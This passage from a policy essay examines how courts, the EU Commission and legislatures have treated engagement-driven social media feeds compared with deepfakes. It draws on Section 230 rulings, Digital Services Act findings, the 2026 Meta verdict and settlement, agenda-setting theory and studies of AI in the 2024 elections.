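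Plaintiffs who wanted to sue over a feed had to persuade judges that ranking was the platform's own conduct, separate from the posts. In *Force v. Facebook*, American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown the group's material to the people most likely to respond to it. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2019. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place material and whom to show it to, so Section 230 protected Facebook when software made those decisions. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook went beyond publishing when it suggested friends or groups, because the suggestions conveyed Facebook's own message and helped build networks of people.

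The Supreme Court took up the same issue in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, sued Google, alleging that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In May 2023 the justices declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because the family's claim appeared likely to fail anyway. In a companion case about Twitter, they described the recommendation algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and found that running them did not amount to aiding terrorism.

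A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The First Amendment therefore protects the platform's choices about what to include and how to order it, much as it protects a newspaper editor's.

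This protection soon became a reason to deny a platform immunity. Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old from Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after TikTok's "For You" feed recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, decided in August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed her mother's lawsuit to continue. The court reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms only against liability for other people's information, so it does not cover a curated feed if the feed is the platform's own speech, as the Supreme Court had suggested in *Moody*.

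Under the two rulings, if ranking is a platform's own speech, legislatures can do little about it, but injured users may be able to sue. Treating ranking as merely passing on other people's speech would block those suits but give legislatures more freedom to regulate. Platforms argue that they should have both protections, because an editor's selection is both an act of expression and what Congress meant to protect in 1996. An appeals court in Virginia came close to that view in 2025, when it held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman who attacked a Charleston church in 2015.

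### The case for treating ranking as speech

The speech objection is easiest to accept when a person has judged the content. If a platform demotes videos that promote extreme diets, it expresses a view about them, and a government that banned the demotion would be overruling an editorial judgement. The weight of 4 on finished videos in the teenager's feed is harder to classify, because it applies equally to recipes and diet diaries, and the company may have no opinion of either. The majority in *Moody* expressly left open how the First Amendment treats feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards.

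On that reasoning, a feed that automatically gives people more of whatever holds their attention has the weakest claim to protection. But few real feeds work that way. TikTok, for example, bans some videos and tries to spread out others on sensitive themes, so its ranking mixes editorial judgement with prediction. A court would have to decide how much judgement a feed needs before the whole feed counts as speech.

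California has tested the objection with a 2024 law that requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor a feed personalised from data about that minor. The law also restricted the display of like counts. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of the limit on feeds stand for the time being, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. It blocked the rule on like counts, concluding that the rule was "not the least restrictive way" to protect minors' mental health (quoted in Kosseff 2026, *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*). Like counts are far easier to see than a feed's ranking, but in this case they were not easier to regulate.

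### Europe's duties on recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes duties about ranking. Most platforms must explain in their terms the main factors their recommender systems use and any options for changing them. The heaviest duties fall on platforms that about 10 percent of the EU's population uses each month, which Peers (2026) describes as subject to a special regime. These platforms must offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

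They also have to assess "systemic risks" every year and reduce them. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) explains that Article 34 requires an assessment of risks that arise from a service's design, functioning or use, including illegal content and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as adapting the recommender system. These are the kind of planning rules Coglianese and Lazer described, since each company has to study its own feed first. Under these rules, a lawful video can contribute to a breach, which was impossible under notice and takedown.

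The European Commission began to use these articles against feeds in 2026. Its preliminary finding on TikTok that February covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. The Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. Stokel-Walker reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

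In July the European Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it proposed that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". It found that users could easily dismiss Meta's existing time-management tools, and that parental controls required too much time and technical skill. Meta replied that the Commission had overlooked its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day (ABC News, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*, 2026).

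The November finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" addressed the ranking formula. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences and to stop relying on viewing time, according to Chan. In the teenager's feed, dropping viewing time moved the friend's birthday above the diet diary. The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies wear off. Martin reports that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok maintains that it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

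Officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken such action against an engagement-driven feed. They had spent two and a half years developing their investigative methods and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They also obtained internal documents, but one official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

All three findings are preliminary, and their legal basis is open to challenge. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan points out that the Act defines neither addictive design nor systemic risk in any detail, and does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay. A company required to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" could hardly have foreseen that this meant turning off autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, and Morgan expects its failure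 to do so to count against it in court. It did publish guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, under which platforms should not expose minors to endless scrolling or automatic video. But those guidelines interpret Article 28, which concerns minors, and the three findings also concern vulnerable adults.

Morgan sees the demands as an opening offer in a negotiation. An instruction to switch off infinite scroll is specific enough for Meta to accept voluntarily and for the public to recognise as a concrete result, long before a court decides whether the Commission may require it. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) of Amnesty International objects that the present law relies on companies' own risk reports and leaves regulators to prove them inadequate. Dittmer wants binding design standards against which companies would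 have to prove that their products are safe. The Commission has proposed one such standard in its KIDS Act, a September bill that, according to Martin, would stop platforms from recommending content to children on the basis of engagement alone.

### A trial about design without the posts

American plaintiffs have challenged the design of feeds in court. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, sued Meta, Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok and Snap over the harm she said their platforms had done to her mental health. To avoid Section 230, her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to Google. It awarded $6 million in damages, half of it punitive.

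Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. They could consider the endless supply of videos, but not what the videos were about. At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, by contrast, the coroner examined both the posts and how they had reached her. Jurors under the Los Angeles instruction could not have followed his reasoning, because it depended on a sequence of posts about self-harm. They would also have struggled with the teenager's feed, since a run of diet diaries is worrying only because of its subject. Section 230 therefore steers plaintiffs towards features they can describe without mentioning content, and away from the spiral of similar videos that the Commission objected to in November.

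The companies also contested the facts. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had blamed social media. YouTube argued she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, the part of its service with infinite scroll. The plaintiff had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, and ten of the twelve jurors agreed that it was.

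Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Legal scholars disagree about whether anyone can separate the two. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University calls the distinction "illusory", because gathering and organising material is part of publishing it. He argues that plaintiffs will always attack a site's design if that lets them get around Section 230. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska compares the platforms to a slot machine that identifies a player's favourite games and starts the next round by itself. He thinks a claim that a company should not have built such a machine has little to do with the moderation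 burdens that Section 230 was meant to prevent.

Each of them describes part of what happened. Both the content and the design must matter, since an endless feed of blank screens would hold nobody's attention, and the same videos on a shelf would not start by themselves. The jury instruction rested on the assumption that the two effects could be separated, which is difficult to do for one person's childhood with any evidence.

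The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed a week later. The appeal may decide whether the distinction between design and content holds. Even if it does, some plaintiffs' claims will remain barred for other reasons. In November, for example, a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

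### The Meta settlement

In the largest case, dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over features that they said encouraged compulsive use. Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023) lists four targets from the main complaint: algorithms that kept users on the platform, "likes", filters that promoted body dysmorphia and infinite scroll. Days before the federal trial in Oakland, California, the Ninth Circuit rejected Meta's attempt to stop the litigation. It held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). The trial opened on 18 August 2026, and eight days later the parties announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion.

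Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the case. Other states and territories joined the wider deal, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that $12 billion is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one, and its night-time block will grow from six hours to nine.

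The table compares the main settlement terms for users under 18 with the changes the Commission had asked Meta to make a month earlier. The terms come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and from analyses by Bansal and Hendrix and by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre.

| Feature | Settlement with the states | Commission's proposal |
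|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Hidden by default | Not mentioned |
| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Time on the app | Two hours a day and none from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits | Effective screen-time breaks |
| Notifications | Off at night and during school by default | Part of the finding, no specific change named |
| Infinite scroll | No rule | Off by default |
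| Personalised ranking | An optional feed without it | Less emphasis on engagement |

Meta also has to identify underage users, respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content, and give an independent auditor access to its systems and data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

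The Meta settlement changed ranking the least. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* calls the algorithmic feed "largely untouched", since Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological one. Few may do so, as internal Meta data showed adoption rates below 2 percent for some of its optional safety tools.

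Some of the settlement's terms still concern posts. Kosseff notes that Meta has to reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", which includes gambling and "risky stunts". He calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that states used the threat of ruinous liability to obtain speech restrictions they could not lawfully impose. Meta had warned that it might face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. The Ninth Circuit had blocked California's rule on like counts, and Meta agreed to a similar one in the settlement. Kosseff adds that Meta cannot waive its users' rights. Defenders of the deal can answer that a company is free to redesign its own product and that a court approved the terms, but Kosseff's objection is strong where the terms name categories of lawful speech.

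### Whether design features are artifacts again

The verdict, the settlement and two of the Commission's findings all treated the feed as a set of named parts. Naming the parts let plaintiffs base claims on them, let a judge order changes to them, and let jurors discuss the feed without discussing any post. California's consent law and the Commission's November finding show that officials can address ranking directly, but most of the binding changes so far concern the named parts.

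Only some of these parts are artifacts. A cosmetic-surgery filter is one, because anyone can open it and see what it does to a face. Infinite scroll is just as easy to find, but its effect takes time to build. A daily time limit is less like an artifact, because it caps a person's total use, which nobody can check without a record. Users cannot see the weights in the ranking formula at all.

A rule about a feature can therefore be easy to check and still fail. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, told Scientific American that Instagram once stopped people with the message "you're all caught up" when they reached the end of the new posts in their feeds. The company later placed suggested posts below the message, so people could keep scrolling. An inspector checking for safety features would still have found the message.

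Time limits are harder to get around in that way, but they don't change how the feed selects videos. At 30 seconds a clip, a user needs five hours to watch the 600 clips in the doubling feed described at the start. A limit of two hours a day would spread them over three days, but if the software remembered the user's habits overnight, the share of sad clips would still reach 32 percent. Watching less each day may still help a teenager who now scrolls until 3 a.m. a good deal.

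Visibility alone doesn't explain which features the settlement covered. Infinite scroll is as easy to see as a like count. The states had named it in 2023, and the Commission wanted it off by default. Yet Bansal and Hendrix quote Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who lists it among the features left unaddressed. The terms were negotiated, so they probably also reflect what Meta was willing to give up, and endless feeds are more valuable to an advertising business than like counts.

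### How long the law took

| Date | Event | Main object |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Congress passes Section 230 | Posts |
| 1998 | US copyright law adopts notice and takedown | Posts |
| 2000 | EU law makes hosts act on known illegal items | Posts |
| 2009 | Facebook makes a ranked feed the default | – |
| 2017 | Germany sets a 24-hour deadline for removals | Posts |
| 2019 | *Force v. Facebook* extends immunity to ranking | Ranking |
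| October 2022 | EU adopts the Digital Services Act | Posts and ranking |
| August 2023 | The Act's duties begin for the largest platforms | Posts and ranking |
| September 2024 | California enacts its law on minors' feeds | Ranking and like counts |
| February 2026 | Commission's first finding on TikTok's design | Features and ranking |
| March 2026 | Los Angeles verdict | Features |
| July 2026 | Commission's finding on Meta's design | Features and ranking |
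| August 2026 | Meta settlement | Features, time and some posts |
| November 2026 | Commission's finding on TikTok's rabbit holes | Ranking |

The EU first regulated illegal items in 2000 and first imposed duties on the largest platforms' feeds 23 years later, but this gap overstates the delay because ranked feeds hardly existed in 2000. Counting from Facebook's change in 2009 gives almost 14 years. The German law of 2017 is a better starting point. The plaintiffs in *Force* had sued over Facebook's algorithms the year before, so the process was already a public complaint when legislators chose to regulate posts. The EU adopted rules on ranking five years after the German law, and they bound the largest platforms a year later. In the United States, Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 for material that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking, but Dittmer describes years of deadlock there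 over children's safety online.

Enforcement adds more delay. According to Morgan, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision against X, formerly Twitter. At the same pace, decisions would come in July 2027 on TikTok's addictive design, December 2027 on Meta's and April 2028 on TikTok's rabbit holes, with appeals to follow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in 2024 and reached its preliminary finding on scrolling, autoplay and notifications nine months before the one on rabbit holes, which required new testing methods. This is only one investigation, but it fits the prediction that the parts of a process that are hardest for outsiders to see take longest to regulate.

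## How visible events and familiar words set the agenda

Legislatures can deal with only a few problems at a time, so a harm has to get their attention before anyone drafts a rule about it. Political scientists were studying this competition for attention decades before AI became a subject of legislation, and their work suggests that a harm is more likely to be noticed if it has a date, a picture and a name. A single fake video can have all three, while a feed whose content changes gradually over several weeks may have none.

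### Four accounts of political attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why Washington takes up some problems and not others. He described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials learn about from statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked on, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and an advocate with a proposal ready has a chance to get it adopted. A train crash, for example, may revive a braking rule that engineers drafted ten years earlier. The doubling feed is unlikely to enter the problem stream, because no agency publishes statistics on how repetitive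 each person's feed has become.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why policy often barely changes for years and then shifts abruptly. Usually a small circle of agencies, companies and specialists controls policy on a subject and shares a favourable view of it. If critics spread a less favourable view and find a new committee or court willing to hear them, the attention they receive attracts more attention, and the circle loses control. This happened with American nuclear power, which officials promoted as cheap and modern in the 1950s. In the 1970s, its dangers dominated the debate.

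A problem that grows steadily can produce a sudden response. Suppose a harm grows by one unit a year, and legislators ignore any gap between the harm and the law that is smaller than ten units. They do nothing for nine years, then make a ten-unit correction in the tenth. The rush of verdicts, settlements and findings about social media feeds in 2026 resembles this pattern of late, sudden attention to a gradual process.

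Thomas Birkland studied the events that set off such bursts in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed an oil spill law the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock. Birkland also found that an event needs people who can make use of it. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers ready to press for safer buildings, and these disasters changed what Congress discussed more than hurricanes, which had no comparable community. The growth in the doubling feed fits almost no part of Birkland's definition, since it is slow and happens to each user separately.

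Fear can also grow without any new event. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein started from the finding that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example. Each time people repeat a warning, the danger becomes easier to recall and therefore seems more plausible, so more people repeat the warning. Some assume that others know something, and some worry that expressing doubt would make them look uncaring.

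The size of the resulting error depends on whether the warnings are independent. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that deepfakes, realistic recordings of people made or altered with AI, will swing an election. Three experts then warn of it, and each warning is twice as likely if the danger is real. If the experts reached their views separately, the official's odds should rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47 percent. If two of them were repeating the third, which the official may not be able to tell, the odds should rise only to 2:9, or 18 percent.

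### From an image to a bill

In November 2023, a video that put the Indian actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread online. The word "deepfake" was already about six years old, so reporters could connect the video to earlier ones, and neither readers nor officials needed much explanation. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of an Indian AI company, recalled in an interview for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) that "every news outlet was covering it" and that the prime minister had called for a ban.

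The link between event and legislation is less clear in the United States. Sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread in late January 2024. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025) cites an Associated Press article of 31 January on how lawmakers were responding, but also an NBC News article of 25 January about states that were already turning their attention to deepfakes. By mid-February, state legislatures were considering 407 AI bills, up from 67 a year earlier, and more than half dated from January (PYMNTS, *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes*). Many legislatures begin their sessions in January, so the images probably publicised bills that sponsors had already planned.

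Hearings are a place to show such images. In 2023 and 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee heard 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One hearing was about election deepfakes and another about journalism. The other four had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation", which left senators free to discuss processes.

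Every step of this sequence would be difficult with a teenager's feed. The teenager has no single picture to send to a reporter, and The Washington Post needed hundreds of users' viewing histories for its story. "Rabbit hole" is a familiar name, but people use it for radicalisation and long sessions as well as for repetition. Any one of her clips would look harmless at a hearing.

Small disadvantages compound as a problem moves from image to name, from name to news story, from story to hearing, and from hearing to bill. A problem with a 90 percent chance of getting through each of these four steps would have a 66 percent chance of becoming a bill. With a 50 percent chance at each step, it would have a 6 percent chance.

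A death can bring a process to officials' attention, as Molly Russell's did. After several deaths that families linked to chatbots, state legislators turned to chatbots too, and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted nearly 100 bills specifically about them. Focusing events can lead officials to a process such as a conversation, as well as to an artifact, when people have something to blame by name, and most people recognise "chatbot" as the name of a product.

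### What the word "deepfake" left out

Daepp and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a word can steer attention. They held 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections. In Taiwan they spoke to "defenders": fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who combat online manipulation. In India they also spoke to "creators", such as influencers and political consultants.

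Defenders in Taiwan and India had expected people to use AI mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, and they had prepared for that. Fact-checking groups in Taiwan taught the public to recognise signs of AI. Indian news outlets and fact-checkers formed coalitions with special units to analyse deepfakes, and groups in both places built or bought detection software. Daepp and colleagues attribute these priorities to the "discursive power" of the word "deepfakes". They mean that the word gave people a picture of the problem, and therefore an idea of who should solve it and how.

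The researchers then sorted the AI portrayals of candidates that people had actually seen.

| Portrayal | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a clone of a candidate's voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as a filter that gave users a candidate's angry face | Deepfakes, such as a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

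Defenders had prepared for hidden, hostile AI content but saw little of it. Indian creators often wanted viewers to notice the AI. One consultant said his team had deliberately made an image "more cartoony", and he believed its message still got across.

Other uses did not portray candidates. In "AIPasta", operators use AI to reword one message many times so that it seems to come from many people. An Indian influencer explained that varied captions helped a hashtag trend, because fact-checkers notice accounts that all post the same words. "Precision propaganda" adapts a message to a narrow group, such as people of one caste and occupation. Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, compared flooding public debate before an election to a denial-of-service attack, in which traffic overwhelms a website.

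A single AIPasta post reads like an ordinary opinion, because the deception lies in how many posts there are and who is behind them. Daepp and colleagues were more concerned about such efforts to dominate public debate than about AI's ability to deceive with a single item. If they are right, the word "deepfake" drew defenders' attention to an artifact and away from a more harmful process.

Their method cannot fully establish that. One researcher coded all the interviews. This kept the coding consistent, and she discussed the themes with colleagues, but nobody repeated the coding independently. The team found many interviewees through earlier ones (snowball sampling), so the defenders may have shared a vocabulary because they knew one another. Taiwan and India both have unusually heavy online propaganda, and the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan. They had no comparison group of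 defenders who thought about the problem in other words. Earlier scandals could have created the expectation, and the word could have merely labelled it. Most defenders do not write laws, so the study offers only indirect evidence about legislators.

### The forecasts for 2024 and what happened

The defenders' expectations were common around the world. As many as 3.7 billion people in 72 countries were due to vote in 2024, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislative Trends in AI-Generated Content* suggests that this timing drew lawmakers' attention to election deepfakes. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* mentions earlier predictions of a "disinformation nightmare". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes several forecasts, including a headline-making one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

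Simon and Altay gathered counts that researchers, fact-checkers and companies made afterwards. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. AI featured in about 6 percent of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected, and Meta put AI's share of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms at under 1 percent. Old methods, such as real pictures with false captions, were far more common.

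Slovakia's 2023 election was one exception. Two days before the vote, a fake recording in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud went viral, and his pro-Russian opponent won. Simon and Altay doubt that the recording decided the result, because distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia were already widespread. They had been sceptical of the forecasts since 2023, partly because voters are hard to persuade by any method.

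The forecasts had spread with little measurement behind them, as Kuran and Sunstein's theory would predict. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to public information. More than a third expressed fear for democratic decision-making, but only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact, through surveys or one-off experiments. Many writers may have had good reasons for concern before data existed, but a reader who saw the same fear in dozens of papers could easily have mistaken repetition for confirmation.

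The share of English-language news stories that mentioned AI, elections and threats together rose after 2022 and had declined by May 2025, according to charts by Simon and Altay. They also argue that some of the attention served AI companies, which benefited from claims that their products were powerful, and politicians, who could appear active without taking on harder questions about democracy.

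A few people were pointing to the process at the time. During the 2024 campaign, Motyl and Gurley argued in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* that social media platforms' distribution systems contributed more to the danger than AI tools did. They wrote that a deepfake nobody sees is like a misleading map on the wall of a desolate cave. They wanted platforms to change the recommendation systems that spread divisive posts and to restore the election teams they had cut. Legislators who concentrated on deepfakes therefore had an alternative available.

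The reassuring counts have the same weakness as the alarming forecasts, since both mostly cover single items. A fact-checker can identify a fake video and add it to a total, but a thousand reworded opinions contain no false statement to check. The low totals are therefore good evidence that deepfakes did not flood the 2024 elections, but much weaker evidence about AIPasta, which its users chose because it is hard to detect.

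### Whether the warnings worked

Deepfakes may have been rare because so many people had worried about them. In February 2024 OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in elections, and many of them announced limits on prompts or plans to label AI content, as The New Republic reported. The fake video of Mandanna also sobered some creators. Jadoun stopped making deepfakes and thought his business was finished. He later signed an ethical pledge with other technologists and put a visible watermark on his work.

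Daepp and colleagues found other signs of deterrence. Indian influencers feared defamation suits and the loss of followers they had spent years attracting. Taiwan had made distributing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison. Indian fact-checkers noticed less use of one voice-cloning service after it introduced a fee of about $1 a month, which was trivial but linked users to their names.

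If fear of exposure was the reason, deepfakes should have been rarest among people with a reputation to lose, which is roughly what the interviews suggest. Sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements, whose makers are often anonymous or already breaking the law, spread widely in both places. Simon and Altay argue instead that deceivers had little need for AI when a false caption on a real photograph would do. Both explanations fit the persistence of false captions, since the new laws and pledges targeted only AI.

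The warnings probably discouraged some campaigns and influencers, so the attention may not have been wasted even though the forecasts failed. But deterrence cannot justify how defenders divided their attention. They had prepared less for anonymous accounts that post reworded opinions, and a defamation law gives little protection against those.

The warnings also made one false accusation of fakery easier to understand. In August 2024, after months of publicity about fakes, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to inflate a crowd in a photograph. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and the Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony of a real image being called a fake.

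### Counts of news stories, documents and bills

Researchers have measured attention to AI at several stages, from news coverage to legislation. The skew towards visible items is much stronger in legislation than in news coverage, where it is weak.

News coverage shows little sign of a skew toward visible outputs. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed articles from six countries and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage, while risks from human-computer interaction, such as relying too heavily on a system, received less. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found societal risks in 50.9 percent of its sample of North American coverage and risks from unsafe content in only 7.6 percent. Broad categories may hide some of the skew, since a story about a fake video of a candidate could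 count as a societal risk.

Federal documents do not show a simple preference for visible outputs either. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted documents from January 2020 to January 2026 and recorded which of 24 risks each mentioned. It counted a risk as well covered if the document set out specific measures against it. The table gives a selection.

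| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it well |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 | 12 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Interaction of multiple AI agents | 9 | 1 |

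Fewer documents cover toxic content, which an official can judge item by item, than overreliance, which develops over time. Security is covered in far more documents than any other risk, although most people can't see a weakness in software. Hung and colleagues observe that well-covered risks tend to match established regulatory categories such as security and privacy. They find gaps where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. These counts suggest that a familiar name helps a risk get attention even when the risk is hard to picture. Agencies, budgets and specialists already exist for cybersecurity, but there are very few for multi-agent risk.

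Some caution is necessary because an AI model classified the documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository team found that the model tended to give too much credit to documents that used governance language. The collection also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it.

State officials who studied AI at length also tended to consider its risks apart from their context. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. They found that the reports emphasised benefits over risks and treated risks briefly and in isolation, whereas academic researchers stressed how technology and society interact. Migineishvili and colleagues come from a field that studies this interaction, and their comparison reflects that. They acknowledge that neither side's view is ideal.

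Legislators writing AI bills have often focused on deepfakes. Nearly half of state AI bills addressed deepfakes when a software lobbyist told Axios, for *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024), "Penalties for deepfakes is the hot topic." In Congress, deepfakes were the subject of 11 of the 41 AI bills on an April 2024 list by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which warned the list might be incomplete. In the next Congress, Mintz's *Senate Passes AI Deepfake Bill, as Congress Considers AI Legislation* (2025) found 13 AI bills by late February. Only one had advanced, and it concerned intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

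The skew is strongest among the bills that pass. Partway through the 2025 sessions, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 1,080 state AI bills, 301 of them (28 percent) about deepfakes. Governors had signed 68 of the deepfake bills, or 23 percent. Fewer than 11 percent of all the AI bills had become law, so at most 50 of the 779 bills on other subjects had been enacted, or about 6 percent. By the end of the year, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, 67 of the 144 new AI laws, nearly half, concerned deepfakes.

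The focus on deepfakes may be largely sensible. Most of the deepfake laws concerned sexual images, where the picture itself harms the victim, however it reached other people. Agenda-setting can explain why legislators introduced 301 deepfake bills. It explains less well why those bills were more than three times as likely to pass as other AI bills, which had all found sponsors too. MultiState calls deepfakes "an easy target", especially the sexual kind, and attributes the failure of so many other AI bills to disagreement among legislators and resistance from industry.

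## What can be inspected, measured and proved

It is easier to prove that someone published a deepfake than that a social media feed harmed someone. To prove that someone published a fake intimate image, a prosecutor needs the image, evidence that it is fake and a link to the person who posted it. She does not have to show how the victim's life would have gone without the image, because the law treats publication itself as the wrong. A family that blames a feed for a teenager's depression usually has to show how the teenager would have fared without the feed, because the clips and the act of recommending them were lawful.

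The family needs a record of what the feed showed and a way to estimate what would have happened without it, and the company holds most of the material for both. Courts can accept less than scientific proof, as the Los Angeles jury did in March 2026. But a legislator who wants to regulate a feed for everyone will be asked for evidence about people in general.

Evidence that a technology has changed something requires a measurement from before the change. Lai and colleagues, who held a workshop on measuring the effects of generative AI, concluded that hospitals and courts are easier to study than public debate because they keep records and are subject to fewer outside influences. Most earlier work on influence operations consists of separate case studies, so nobody can say with confidence whether AI has increased such operations.

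### How many people an experiment needs

The cleanest comparison comes from an experiment. Researchers assign some people at random to a changed feed, leave the rest with the usual one and compare the two groups' average answers. People differ for many reasons unrelated to the feed, however, and those differences can hide a small effect. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people spread around the average. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people required:

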